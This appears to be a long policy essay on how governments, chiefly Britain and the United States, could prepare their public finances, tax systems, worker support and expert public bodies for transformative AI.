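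In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would change the triple lock from April 2030. The savings would help fund a National Care Service (Self, 2026, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*). The OBR expects the reform to remove the triple lock's ratchet effect and significantly slow the rise in pension costs, but says the overall effect depends on what the new care system costs. Cribb, writing for the IFS in *New triple lock much improved but not perfect*, judged that the change would not save enough to pay for universal social care.

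Burnham's decision is evidence against Bourne's claim that politicians do nothing without a crisis. It also supports the worry that politicians spend what they save, since ministers found a use for this money more than three years before the savings begin. Ending the ratchet probably won't stop a wage boom from raising pensions, because pensions can rise with wages without it.

### Costs before benefits

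Moody's, which rates how likely governments and companies are to repay their debts, expects AI to bring productivity gains averaging 1.5 per cent a year across 106 countries. Even so, Bove (2026), in *Before AI gains materialize*, reported that Moody's warned governments in a February note not to treat AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall". They would have to pay for infrastructure and support for workers before most of the growth arrived. Moody's added that falling revenue from taxes on labour could cancel out gains in other revenue.

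Spending that governments label as AI is small, often a fraction of 1 per cent of GDP. Larger sums go through state companies and investment funds. China's state grid companies are starting a 5 trillion yuan expansion for AI and data centres, equal to about 4 per cent of GDP. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has announced a $20 billion project, equal to 9 per cent of GDP. South Korea's new fund plans to invest 5.7 per cent of GDP over five years, almost entirely in high-tech industries. If such projects fail, the state could end up covering losses that never appeared in a department's budget.

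These examples come from countries where the state is investing heavily, so they are less relevant to places where private firms pay for the data centres. Moody's also sees a drawback in holding back, since a government with weak finances has to choose between taking on more fiscal risk now and waiting longer for growth from AI. The note is therefore a good reason not to spend the gains from AI before they arrive, but a weaker reason to delay investment.

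### Room to borrow as preparation

For people who expect transformative AI, the most persuasive reason to repair the public finances may be that low debt is a way to prepare for it. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, the government would have to borrow immediately, and the OBR warns that high debt leaves less room to do so. In one of its scenarios, a major shock hits about every nine years and each time adds around 10 per cent of GDP to debt, or about £310 billion in today's economy.

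An early correction would fairly quickly create room to borrow. Keeping fiscal policy tighter by 3.8 per cent of GDP for five years would leave debt about 19 per cent of GDP lower than it would otherwise be, enough to absorb nearly two such shocks, ignoring any damage the tightening did to growth. But the OBR's correction begins in 2031–32, after AI has overtaken human experts in the government's Take-Off scenario. Ministers who think AI could advance that fast need a plan for borrowing with debt at roughly its present level.

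High debt is also a problem if AI succeeds. Riedl cites studies suggesting that demand for AI investment could raise interest rates in advanced economies by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. With debt at 95 per cent of GDP, a rise of 0.4 points would eventually cost Britain about £12 billion a year, most of the October headroom. The cost would be about £5 billion if debt were 40 per cent of GDP, close to its level before the 2008 financial crisis. The OBR already expects debt interest to rise from £109 billion in 2025–26 to £160 billion in 2031–32.

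### Whether repair has to come first

Under these arguments, a government can still prepare for AI before it finishes repairing its finances. A specialist unit costing £100 million a year would cost less than a thousandth of a fiscal correction of 3.8 per cent of GDP, so cancelling it would make no visible difference to the debt. "Repair first" is a much better rule for large commitments, such as state-funded data centres or tax cuts that rely on future growth.

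Repairing the public finances and preparing for AI can compete for ministers' time, because pension and tax reforms are slow and unpopular, and for staff. A Treasury that cut every department's running costs by the same proportion could easily lose the few officials who understand AI, and their departure would save very little money.

Neglecting AI is a fiscal risk too. Moody's has said that artificial general intelligence could displace workers on a mass scale and weaken government revenues, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Moody's Warns AI Could Redefine Sovereign and Corporate Credit by 2030* (2025). In January, Moody's Ratings (2026) listed major white-collar layoffs and, separately, a jump in government borrowing costs among the risks to credit. A country could suffer both at once, and forecasting that danger takes people who follow how firms use AI.

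They could also help the Treasury choose how to repair the public finances. Letting income tax thresholds rise with prices instead of wages would reduce debt more than any other policy change that the OBR tests. By 2075–76 it would raise revenue by 6 per cent of GDP, before counting any effect on people's willingness to work, and about two-thirds of the income distribution would face a tax rate of 40 per cent or more. Most of that money would come from wages. If AI shifted income from workers to the owners of capital, the change would raise much less than planned, just as more people needed support.

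## The case for changing taxes and benefits before AI erodes the tax base

Some economists think reforming taxes and benefits is the most important preparation for AI, because a government that waited might have to design replacement taxes during a jobs crisis. The AI developer OpenAI has also warned that AI could expand profits and capital gains while eroding the payroll taxes that fund pensions and health care, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*.

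*Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) describes the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax (VAT) as responses, sometimes late ones, to major shifts in the economy.

### How much revenue depends on wages

The OBR projects that income tax and National Insurance will provide about 45 per cent of the British government's non-interest revenue in 2030–31, most of it from pay rather than from pensions, rents and savings. In *Has Britain run out of “other people” to tax?*, Neidle (2026) points out that Britain taxes ordinary wages unusually lightly and has relied on higher earners, among others, to make up the difference. The Treasury would therefore lose far more if AI replaced well-paid lawyers than if it replaced the same number of clerks.

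The revenue lost in a shift from wages to capital would depend on the gap between the two tax rates. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) assume that the richest fifth of American households would pay about 15 per cent in federal tax on extra capital income from AI. Those households pay an average of 25.9 per cent on all their income. If income equal to 10 per cent of GDP were taxed at the lower rate instead of the higher one, the federal government would lose about 1.1 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $340 billion.

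The estimated loss would nearly double using the tax rates calculated by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who put the effective American rate at around 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on equipment and software. Michel disputes the comparison between the two rates in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, partly because firms can deduct all their wage costs in the year they pay them.

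### Which taxes would still work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments could tax if machines could do essentially all economically valuable work. This is a stricter test of transformative AI than the usual comparison with the industrial revolution.

They begin with the most that a tax on wages could ever raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = L ÷ (1 + ε × L)

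Here L is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and ε measures how strongly the amount of work responds to the share of pay that workers keep. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 49 per cent of GDP when workers receive 65 per cent of national income. It falls to 26 per cent when their share is 30 per cent, and to less than 10 per cent when their share is 10 per cent. Reaching these maximums would take tax rates of 75 to 95 per cent, so governments would raise much less in practice. But AI might also make GDP much larger, and wage taxes could then raise more money than today even if they shrank as a share of GDP.

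Korinek and Lockwood expect the best mix of taxes to change in two stages:

| Stage | Taxes on wages | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
| Machines replace workers, but people still consume most output | Negligible | Main source | Supporting |
| AI systems produce most output and keep a growing share for their own purposes | Negligible | Negligible | Main source |

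They prefer consumption taxes to capital taxes in the middle stage because consumption taxes discourage saving less. Suppose someone has £100 and can earn 5 per cent a year on it. Without tax, they can spend £100 now or £432 in 30 years. A 25 per cent tax on consumption reduces those amounts to £80 and £346, so waiting still multiplies what they can buy by 4.3. With a 30 per cent tax on investment income instead, they can still spend £100 now but only £281 in 30 years, which makes waiting less attractive. Less saving means less investment, and an economy that runs on machines depends almost entirely on investment.

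A consumption tax would still reach the wealthy if wages disappeared, because people pay it whenever they spend what they own. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a permanent 25 per cent rate has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. Without wages, only the levy remains, and the government can pay the proceeds back to everyone in equal amounts. Retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings would have good reason to object.

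The United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its other taxes, and high rates encourage evasion. Once a government can't raise the rate any further, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on capital income. At every stage they would also tax rents, which are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. Land, radio spectrum and monopolies can produce rents, and taxing those rents doesn't deter investment. In practice, though, it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

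In the final stage, AI systems reinvest most of what they produce, so taxes on human spending don't reach that output. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. With other standard assumptions, it is about 11 per cent. Both figures assume that a government could still collect taxes from systems that control most of the economy, which would be doubtful in a future like the UK government's Take-Off scenario.

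The middle stage matters more for policy now, but the argument for taxing consumption in that stage suits the United States better than Britain. Korinek and Lockwood model a single country where the owners of capital spend at home. In the Transformation Economy scenario, most of the profits from AI in Britain go overseas. VAT would cover what British people bought but not what foreign shareholders spent elsewhere, so VAT revenue could shrink along with British incomes. Labour's tax lock also rules out raising the VAT rate.

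### Ansell's plan for Britain

Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell proposed a sequence of British tax reforms in IPPR's *Taxing times*. IPPR is a think tank close to the prime minister's team, according to The National (2026). Over the next five to ten years, Ansell would tax capital gains at the same rates as income, with an allowance for investment. Later reforms would replace council tax, paid for living in a home, and stamp duty, paid for buying one, with an annual tax of about 0.65 per cent of a property's value. Pensioners with high earnings would pay an extra 2 per cent in National Insurance, as younger workers do.

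Ansell suggests that if AI concentrates wealth or causes mass unemployment, governments could introduce a progressive consumption tax, a tax on AI use and, in the extreme case, a tax on unearned returns from AI.

The progressive consumption tax would leave a basic amount of spending tax-free. With a £15,000 allowance and a 25 per cent rate, for example, someone who spent £20,000 would pay £1,250, or about 6 per cent of their spending, while someone who spent £200,000 would pay £46,250, or 23 per cent. Shops can't know how much each customer has already spent that year, so the tax authority would have to calculate each person's spending as income minus saving. Alternatively, the government could charge everyone VAT and send back a fixed payment, which is much simpler and has almost the same effect.

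Ansell's nearer-term reforms would make revenue less dependent on wages whether or not AI transforms the economy. They also cause the most political trouble. Ansell recalls in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (2026) that newspaper columnists and the then shadow chancellor attacked the charge on working pensioners, a tiny part of the package. The proposals on AI, which Ansell considers far more significant, made no tabloid headlines.

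### Taxing AI directly

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a tax on data centres' electricity to a tax on robotaxis. Depending on the design, data centre operators, chip importers, AI companies or employers who automate would pay the tax.

A token tax is a charge on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies would report how many they processed and pay tax on them. Ansell argues that British firms would pay a tax that their foreign rivals avoided, and that Britain would have to ask American and Chinese companies to submit to continuous auditing for its benefit. Ansell therefore favours an international agreement, though The National notes that one faces political obstacles in Washington and elsewhere.

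Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers use them and would exempt businesses, as VAT in effect does. Otherwise the tax would build up along the supply chain, since a bank would pay it on its own AI use and again through its accountants' fees. But most job losses would come from business use, so the exemption would leave out the activity many supporters want to tax. Ordinary VAT already covers the products businesses make with AI, and it isn't clear what a separate token tax would add. Tokens are also a poor measure of value, since a short answer that saves a day of legal work would be taxed less than a long, useless one.

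A compute tax is a charge on computing power or the hardware that provides it. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that it would discourage the training that improves models and would raise less money as training became more efficient. Korinek and Lockwood class it as a tax on capital and would mostly save it for the final stage. According to City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers*, Ansell's paper also warned that taxes on computing operations could be difficult to design and collect.

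Some supporters want taxes to slow or redirect AI as well as raise money. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which found that taxing technology that replaces workers could encourage firms to develop tools that help workers instead. Such a tax stops working this way once labour has lost most of its value. Gordon and Patel point out that slowing AI also conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax high enough to slow AI sharply would leave less AI to tax.

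A tax on AI companies' profits avoids some of these problems, but the law has to define an AI company. Chip makers, cloud providers and banks that train their own models all profit from AI. If the law covered only businesses that mainly sell AI, large companies could report the profits in other divisions. If it covered every company, officials would have to calculate how much of each one's profit came from AI, a task Dynan and colleagues call "daunting". Capital can also move abroad, so a country that raised taxes on capital would collect less and lose more investment if it acted alone than if other countries did the same.

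### Owning part of the gains

A government can also receive part of AI profits by owning shares in AI companies. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, propose a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI. In an earlier version of their proposal, companies that develop generative AI would pay a one-time tax in their own shares. A government could instead set up a sovereign wealth fund and buy shares with tax revenue or borrowed money.

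Korinek and Lockwood like public funds because such funds work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns an ordinary return. If profits soar while wages stagnate, the fund grows just as revenue from wage taxes weakens. Dynan and colleagues add that companies can use accounting tricks to reduce their taxes so that shareholders receive more, but the state would be a shareholder too. A British fund that bought foreign shares could also earn profits that British taxes can't reach.

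A fund has to be large to replace much lost revenue. At a return of 4 per cent a year, replacing revenue worth 1 per cent of GDP would take a fund worth 25 per cent of GDP, or about £775 billion in Britain. A fund that started at 5 per cent of GDP would be big enough only if its value rose fivefold relative to GDP. Buying shares with borrowed money is a bet that they will earn more than the interest on the debt. Forecasters who counted the expected returns without allowing for this risk would make the public finances look healthier than they were.

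Dynan and colleagues raise other practical problems. Many AI companies are privately held, so a fund that bought only listed shares might miss much of their early growth. Investing in private companies would be complicated and bring some highly visible losses. Ministers might also be tempted to use the fund to favour particular firms. Putting the shares into individual citizens' accounts would make such favouritism harder, but people could sell too early or invest badly.

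### Helping people who lose their jobs

Dynan and colleagues assess several kinds of support for displaced workers, using American examples. Unemployment insurance usually pays about half a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It already exists, and officials don't have to find out whether AI caused the job loss. But someone whose occupation is shrinking may need more than six months to retrain, and longer benefits tend to make people search less urgently for work.

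Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Before any cap, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. Studies found that eligible workers were more likely to find jobs than similar workers who were not eligible, and that the two groups had about the same long-run earnings.

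If only workers who lost their jobs to AI could claim wage insurance, officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Dynan and colleagues suggest using signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs or falling employment in an occupation. A more basic limit is that wage insurance pays only people who find another job. It would do little for those who needed help most if AI left a permanent shortage of work.

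Training programmes have a mixed record. The more successful ones screen applicants, prepare them for occupations with strong local demand and support them throughout. If AI keeps changing what employers want, short courses that people can repeat will probably work better than long ones.

A universal basic income would reach everyone, employed or not, but paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and debt interest.

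### Waiting, starting small or setting triggers

Nobody knows which of these measures a country will need. Dynan and colleagues set out three ways a government could handle this uncertainty. It can wait until the effects of AI are clearer and then design a targeted response. It can start small programmes now, such as limited wage insurance or share purchases, and expand them if necessary. Or it can pass a law that brings a policy into force automatically when an indicator such as unemployment crosses a set level. Dynan and colleagues suspect that acting early would cost little, but they haven't estimated how much.

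Their main evidence against waiting is the "China shock", a surge of Chinese imports that eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007. Much of the policy discussion began only after the damage was entrenched. Employment in the worst-hit places generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs. Few laid-off workers returned to work there.

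In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time, a bigger disruption than the China shock. The disruption is spread across the country, so whole towns are less likely to collapse. They warn that delaying reform could be especially harmful if the gains from AI go to a small group of owners, who might become powerful enough to block it.

The China shock is weaker evidence for small programmes than it first appears. The United States already had a programme for displaced workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962, but many people still suffered lasting harm when Chinese imports arrived. The programme's authorisation has since lapsed, and workers laid off after June 2022 can't claim. A small programme is useful only if it expands when people need it, which is a good reason to write the expansion into law.

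That means choosing a trigger. Dynan and colleagues suggest no thresholds, but a made-up example shows why choosing one is difficult. Suppose unemployment is normally 4.5 per cent, and wage insurance starts once it has been at least 6 per cent for six months.

An ordinary recession could start the scheme even if AI had nothing to do with the job losses, for example if a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 7 per cent. With wage insurance this is a tolerable mistake, since the workers would need help anyway. With a token tax it would be worse, because the tax would raise firms' costs during a slump. The risk is real for lawmakers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an American proposal to pay for work in areas such as construction and child care if AI causes mass unemployment.

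In a sudden AI shock, the trigger would start wage insurance late. If unemployment rose by a quarter of a percentage point a month, it would take six months to reach 6 per cent, and wage insurance would start a year into the shock at the earliest. An American worker who lost a job at the start of the shock would have run out of unemployment benefit about six months before wage insurance began.

A slow shock would be even harder to detect. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over 30 years, while the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points. If both changed at a steady pace, unemployment would take more than 22 years to reach the threshold. By then, 3 in every 100 adults would have left the labour force, and the unemployment rate excludes them.

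The share of adults in work is a better indicator because it also captures people who have stopped looking for work. If 62 per cent of adults were in the labour force at the start of the same scenario, the share in work would fall by 2 percentage points within about 12 years. An ageing population also lowers that share, so the law would need to measure it among people aged, say, 25 to 54.

Triggers don't work well for public share purchases. By the time official statistics show a large rise in profits, investors will probably have bid up AI companies' shares, and the fund would have to pay the higher price. A government that wants shares as insurance has to start buying early.

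### Repairing existing taxes or borrowing first

Some analysts doubt that AI justifies new taxes. Bunn and Muresianu stress in *Will the AI Apocalypse Come for the Tax Code?* that AI's economic effects are still unknown, although many commentators already want serious changes to the tax system. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that supporters of a compute tax rely on overconfident predictions.

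Gordon and Patel worry about AI but think old weaknesses in the tax system matter more. The United States taxes capital income lightly, and its debt keeps rising in every scenario Dynan and colleagues model, even though AI improves the outlook. Gordon and Patel suggest options such as raising taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, and ending a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. They fear that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion" that lawmakers had solved the problem.

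This is the most persuasive of the replies. Broader taxes on capital would raise money even if AI disappointed, and more if profits soared, and nobody would have to define an AI company. Korinek and Lockwood would object to taxing ordinary returns more heavily, but there is some common ground, since they point out that American firms that borrow to invest can sometimes deduct so much that the tax system subsidises them. Removing that subsidy would make sense with or without transformative AI. Ansell's capital gains reform would too, because its investment allowance would protect ordinary returns.

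A finance ministry could also reply that it can borrow through a shock and change taxes afterwards. Losing revenue worth 1.1 per cent of GDP a year for five years, as in the American example, would add about 5.5 per cent of GDP to debt before interest and extra benefit payments. That is roughly half of what the OBR expects a typical major shock to add in Britain. Korinek and Lockwood's own analysis gives this reply some support. They think a move from taxing labour to taxing consumption need not be very disruptive, and many countries already have VAT. Britain could raise its VAT rate quickly, whereas the United States would first have to create a national VAT.

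Borrowing works well for temporary losses. If income moved permanently from wages to capital, the shortfall would return every year, and the government would eventually have to raise taxes anyway, while carrying more debt and perhaps facing stronger opposition from the owners of AI companies. It would also need to recognise early that the loss was permanent, which could be difficult because a lasting fall in the labour share could look much like an ordinary recession in the first year or two.

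## The case for building expert public bodies first

Officials who follow how companies use AI would have a better chance of telling a lasting fall in the labour share from a recession. Some people conclude that governments should pay for expertise first, because every later decision depends on it. Without it, a treasury can't tell whether a department's promised savings from AI are realistic, and a parliament will struggle to write a tax that AI companies can't easily avoid.

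The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* lists six urgent steps for Europe, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The think tank reasons that governments need their own technical staff to carry out any of its other recommendations.

Mahmood (2026) makes a similar case in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump. Mahmood argues that a small team of analysts could have foreseen AI's rising demand for electricity years in advance, letting the government start removing barriers to new power supply sooner. This is partly hindsight, because people remember trends that continued better than the ones that stopped. Researchers outside government had also published figures on the growth of AI computing by 2022, so officials could have read the forecast without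 employing anyone to make it. But they lacked a team whose job was to notice such findings and work out what the government should do about them.

### Why governments can't rely on bought advice

*AI in government* (Lewis, 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, explains how outsourcing can weaken a government's judgement. Contractors do most of the US federal government's IT work, and agencies tend to let them define the problem as well as solve it, so a company that sells chatbots will probably conclude that the agency needs one. When agencies moved to cloud computing, many became dependent on a single supplier, and falling computing costs rarely saved the government money. An agency could pay a consultancy to check a supplier's claims, but it would still need someone on its own staff who could judge the consultancy's work.

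AI companies know the most about their own models, so their advice is valuable but hard to check. The New Statesman (2026) describes British ministers hearing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explain how AI would bring growth and a faster, more productive government. Hassabis may be right, but Google sells AI, so ministers also need advice from people who don't sell it. The problem is worse in the European Union, which has no leading AI companies. Policymakers there often rely on outside information and struggle to assess technical claims, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*.

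Hiring experts only when a crisis comes would be slow. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an article for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI experts outside the US government form standby teams that could join it in an emergency. A commenter on LessWrong replied that officials would still have to approve, buy and learn to use whatever the outsiders had prepared, which might take as long as developing it themselves.

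*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that a government remains responsible for work it outsources. If a supplier's software wrongly stops someone's benefits, the claimant will complain to the department, which needs staff who can find the fault. A government can still buy plenty of specialist help, as long as it employs enough experts to know what to ask for and to check that it was delivered.

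### Five proposed designs

The main proposals differ most in what the new body could make other people do.

| Design | Main job | Powers | Independence | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for Superintelligence (UK) | Advise public bodies and audit their readiness for AI | Advice and audits | Modelled on the OBR | A watchdog, alongside a council of AI ministers |
| Taskforce with one mission (UK) | Secure access to advanced AI | Its own budget and the right to direct some departments | Low, since it works for the prime minister | The centre of government |
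| CAISI with a legal mandate (US) | Test models, help agencies, track progress and set standards | Coordination of agencies, but no compulsion of companies | A statute would protect its mission | The Department of Commerce |
| AI regulator (UK) | Test models and control their release | Compelling access, setting conditions and intervening | Depends on its statute | A dedicated regulator |
| AGI Preparedness Report (EU) | Recommend a strategy | None | Authors reach their own conclusions | Commissioned by the Commission's president |

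*Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, proposed the Office for Superintelligence. De Minckwitz warned that "incrementalism is no longer enough" because existing political and regulatory structures don't suit the speed of technological change. The office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit the government's preparedness, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. Each department would have an AI minister, and these ministers would form a council that maintained rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to take AI training. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, endorsed the report.

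The comparison with the OBR is only partly convincing. The OBR's forecasts constrain chancellors only because the government has fiscal rules to meet. There is no such rule for AI, so an audit that found the health department badly prepared wouldn't oblige anyone to act. Ministers could create one, for example by promising that every department would test its plans against the official AI scenarios by a certain date. An AI office would also need information that belongs to private companies, most of them American, whereas the OBR works mainly with the government's own figures.

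The European proposal is for a report rather than a permanent body. The Centre for Future Generations and its co-authors, from RAND Europe, Oxford and other institutions, think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They want the president of the European Commission to commission an AGI Preparedness Report, inspired by Mario Draghi's report on the EU's competitiveness. Someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility would lead the work and finish it within months. National leaders would then discuss the report at a dedicated meeting. It would identify which AI capabilities Europe could buy from partners and which it needed to control itself. It would also divide the work between the EU and its member states, which is useful because defence and intelligence are national responsibilities.

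A good report could get 27 governments to plan on the same assumptions. But it would go out of date quickly, as the British government's 2023 AI scenarios did, and a team that disbanded after publication couldn't update it. The proposal would be much stronger if some of the team stayed on as permanent staff.

A legal mandate can protect a testing institute from politicians or give it power over companies. Mahmood wants Congress to protect CAISI by setting out its roles in statute and giving it a regular budget of $50–100 million a year. Companies would still share information with CAISI voluntarily, and it would report every quarter to national security leaders on international competition in AI.

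In Britain, campaigners have focused on power over companies. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, wants a regulator that can compel companies to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* reproduces a petition to let AISI itself block dangerous models. The forum post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes a compromise that the Tony Blair Institute proposed in 2023. A national laboratory, AI Sentinel, would serve as the "brain" of a regulator, because the institute expected controlling AI to remain a research problem.

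### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce was a temporary unit inside the business department, as the government told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, attribute its success to measurable aims, such as doses delivered by a given date, and to unusual freedom. The taskforce had a ring-fenced budget, fast approval from ministers, use of several departments' powers, and permission to make bets that might fail.

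Britain gave about 132 million Covid vaccinations in 2021. One study estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England by March 2023. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* praises the Vaccine Taskforce but also credits decades of research, Britain's strength in clinical trials and existing networks of experts. Governments preparing for transformative AI have much less existing research and expertise to build on.

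Freedom from normal rules can also go badly wrong. Keenan notes in *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, a comment for the Institute for Government, that it produced both the success with vaccines and the scandal over buying protective equipment in the pandemic. The Vaccine Taskforce had outside experts who understood vaccine development and the pharmaceutical industry. This supports putting expertise first, since quick approval is much safer when the buyers understand what they are buying.

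Britain has already tried the model on AI. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the 2023 taskforce, which later became AISI, would have the agility and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) cites the same precedent for the prime minister's new AI Taskforce.

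Coleman and Lawrence worry that the new taskforce will try to do too much. They would give it the single mission of building enough bargaining power before the next election to guarantee Britain lasting access to advanced AI. In June 2026 the United States required licences for Anthropic to provide its two most advanced models to foreigners, and British users lost access for about three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence would offer American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain in return for guaranteed access. The taskforce could direct the energy and housing ministries to speed up grid connections and planning approval. It would also ensure that Britain controlled enough computing power to keep critical services running if access stopped again.

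Giving the taskforce a single mission makes sense because its work has no obvious end point, but this mission depends partly on the US government. The taskforce could meet every domestic target and an American president could still withdraw access. Backup computing for critical services would be a better test of the taskforce's work, because Britain could build it and check that it worked.

### Hiring, procurement and legal authority in the United States

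American proposals explain in the most detail why governments struggle to build expertise. Mahmood starts with pay. In 2025 the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. No government can compete for the most famous researchers. Meta reportedly offered one of them €190 million, more than the annual budget of CAISI, AISI or the EU's AI Office, according to the legal research organisation LawAI (2026). But paying 100 engineers $500,000 each would cost only $50 million a year, so for most specialists the obstacle is the pay cap rather than the budget.

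Federal hiring rules require agencies to rank candidates rigidly, but agencies can skip much of this process for AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood therefore thinks attracting good candidates is now harder than selecting them. Many candidates see government as slow and unrewarding, and those from industry may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

One remedy is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025. It places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. Mahmood proposes that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of their salaries, which implies average pay of about $150,000. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests that many people will accept lower pay for a while, though it reveals little about their skills. But fellows take their knowledge with them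 when they leave.

Mahmood also suggests a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. A third option would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules. This is the most direct remedy because it lifts the pay cap for the few people who are hardest to recruit.

Procurement rules also cause delays, because the Pentagon has to classify spending as research, procurement or maintenance, while companies keep developing AI software as customers use it. A purchase that seems to need all three kinds of money can take months longer or fall through. Mahmood would let the Pentagon buy AI from a single fund, as a pilot scheme has allowed on a small scale since 2019, and would give more civilian agencies the Pentagon's flexible contracting powers.

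Government buyers also need to understand AI. A federal training programme for them had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, although the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff. Mahmood proposes adding the course to the certificates that buyers already need.

Agencies that handle secrets need secure computers too. In 2025 the US military command responsible for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work, and its chief data officer called this a "really huge" amount of computing power. Commercial data centres were using tens or hundreds of thousands of similar chips. Mahmood wants secure centres with at least 100,000 chips, partly owned or paid for by private companies. Unlike the hiring reforms, these centres would cost billions of dollars and compete with other large investments.

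The last obstacle is legal authority. No statute establishes CAISI, so a new administration could easily change its purpose. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it 15 tasks, many more than its 20 to 30 staff could do well, and a statute could set priorities among them. Mahmood also wants the law to bar CAISI from work on diversity, equity and inclusion. That would protect CAISI from political pressure from one side by writing the other side's preference into law, and it might stop CAISI from testing whether AI systems discriminate.

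### Slow adoption inside government

Vaintrob argues that a government that is slow to use AI will also struggle to oversee it. Companies with advanced AI can act faster and in more complicated ways, and regulators who work without it fall behind. Companies also earn money and gain experience from each generation of AI, which helps them adopt the next one.

Even a constant delay can produce a growing gap. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, and a government's AI is always a year behind companies' AI. When companies' AI can do four-hour tasks, the government's can do one-hour tasks. A year later, companies' AI can do 16-hour tasks and the government's can do four-hour ones, so the gap has grown from three hours to 12.

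Vaintrob also worries that a government that is slow to adopt AI will suddenly rush to do so after an embarrassing failure or during a crisis. Agencies might then install powerful systems without testing them properly. There might also be fewer suppliers by then, which would weaken the government's bargaining position.

In 2025 Vaintrob reported that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Federal adoption has since accelerated but remains concentrated in a few large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Companies have also sped up, so faster federal adoption doesn't show that the gap between the sectors has narrowed. The concentration fits Vaintrob's concern that agencies which master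 AI could gain influence over those that don't.

Using AI and overseeing it are different skills, though. A benefits office that drafts letters with a chatbot learns little about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The argument is much stronger for agencies that could use AI in oversight, such as by testing new models or checking that companies obey export controls. Vaintrob would help these agencies first, along with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

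Adoption could also make oversight worse. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted *The AI Adoption Gap* to discuss the risks more fully, beginning with the government's growing dependence on AI systems. Vaintrob accepts that relying on AI may weaken oversight of the companies that supply it and suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

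### Whether ordinary departments would change

A new unit can succeed while the rest of the government stays the same. Keenan argues that if a problem needs a special team exempt from the normal rules, the rules need changing, and that running many taskforces could take up the ministerial time needed to change them. Keenan's *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* adds that taskforces have no formal powers by default. Badly designed ones duplicate work or sideline officials who already know the subject. Keenan recommends a small core team, helped by officials who keep their existing jobs.

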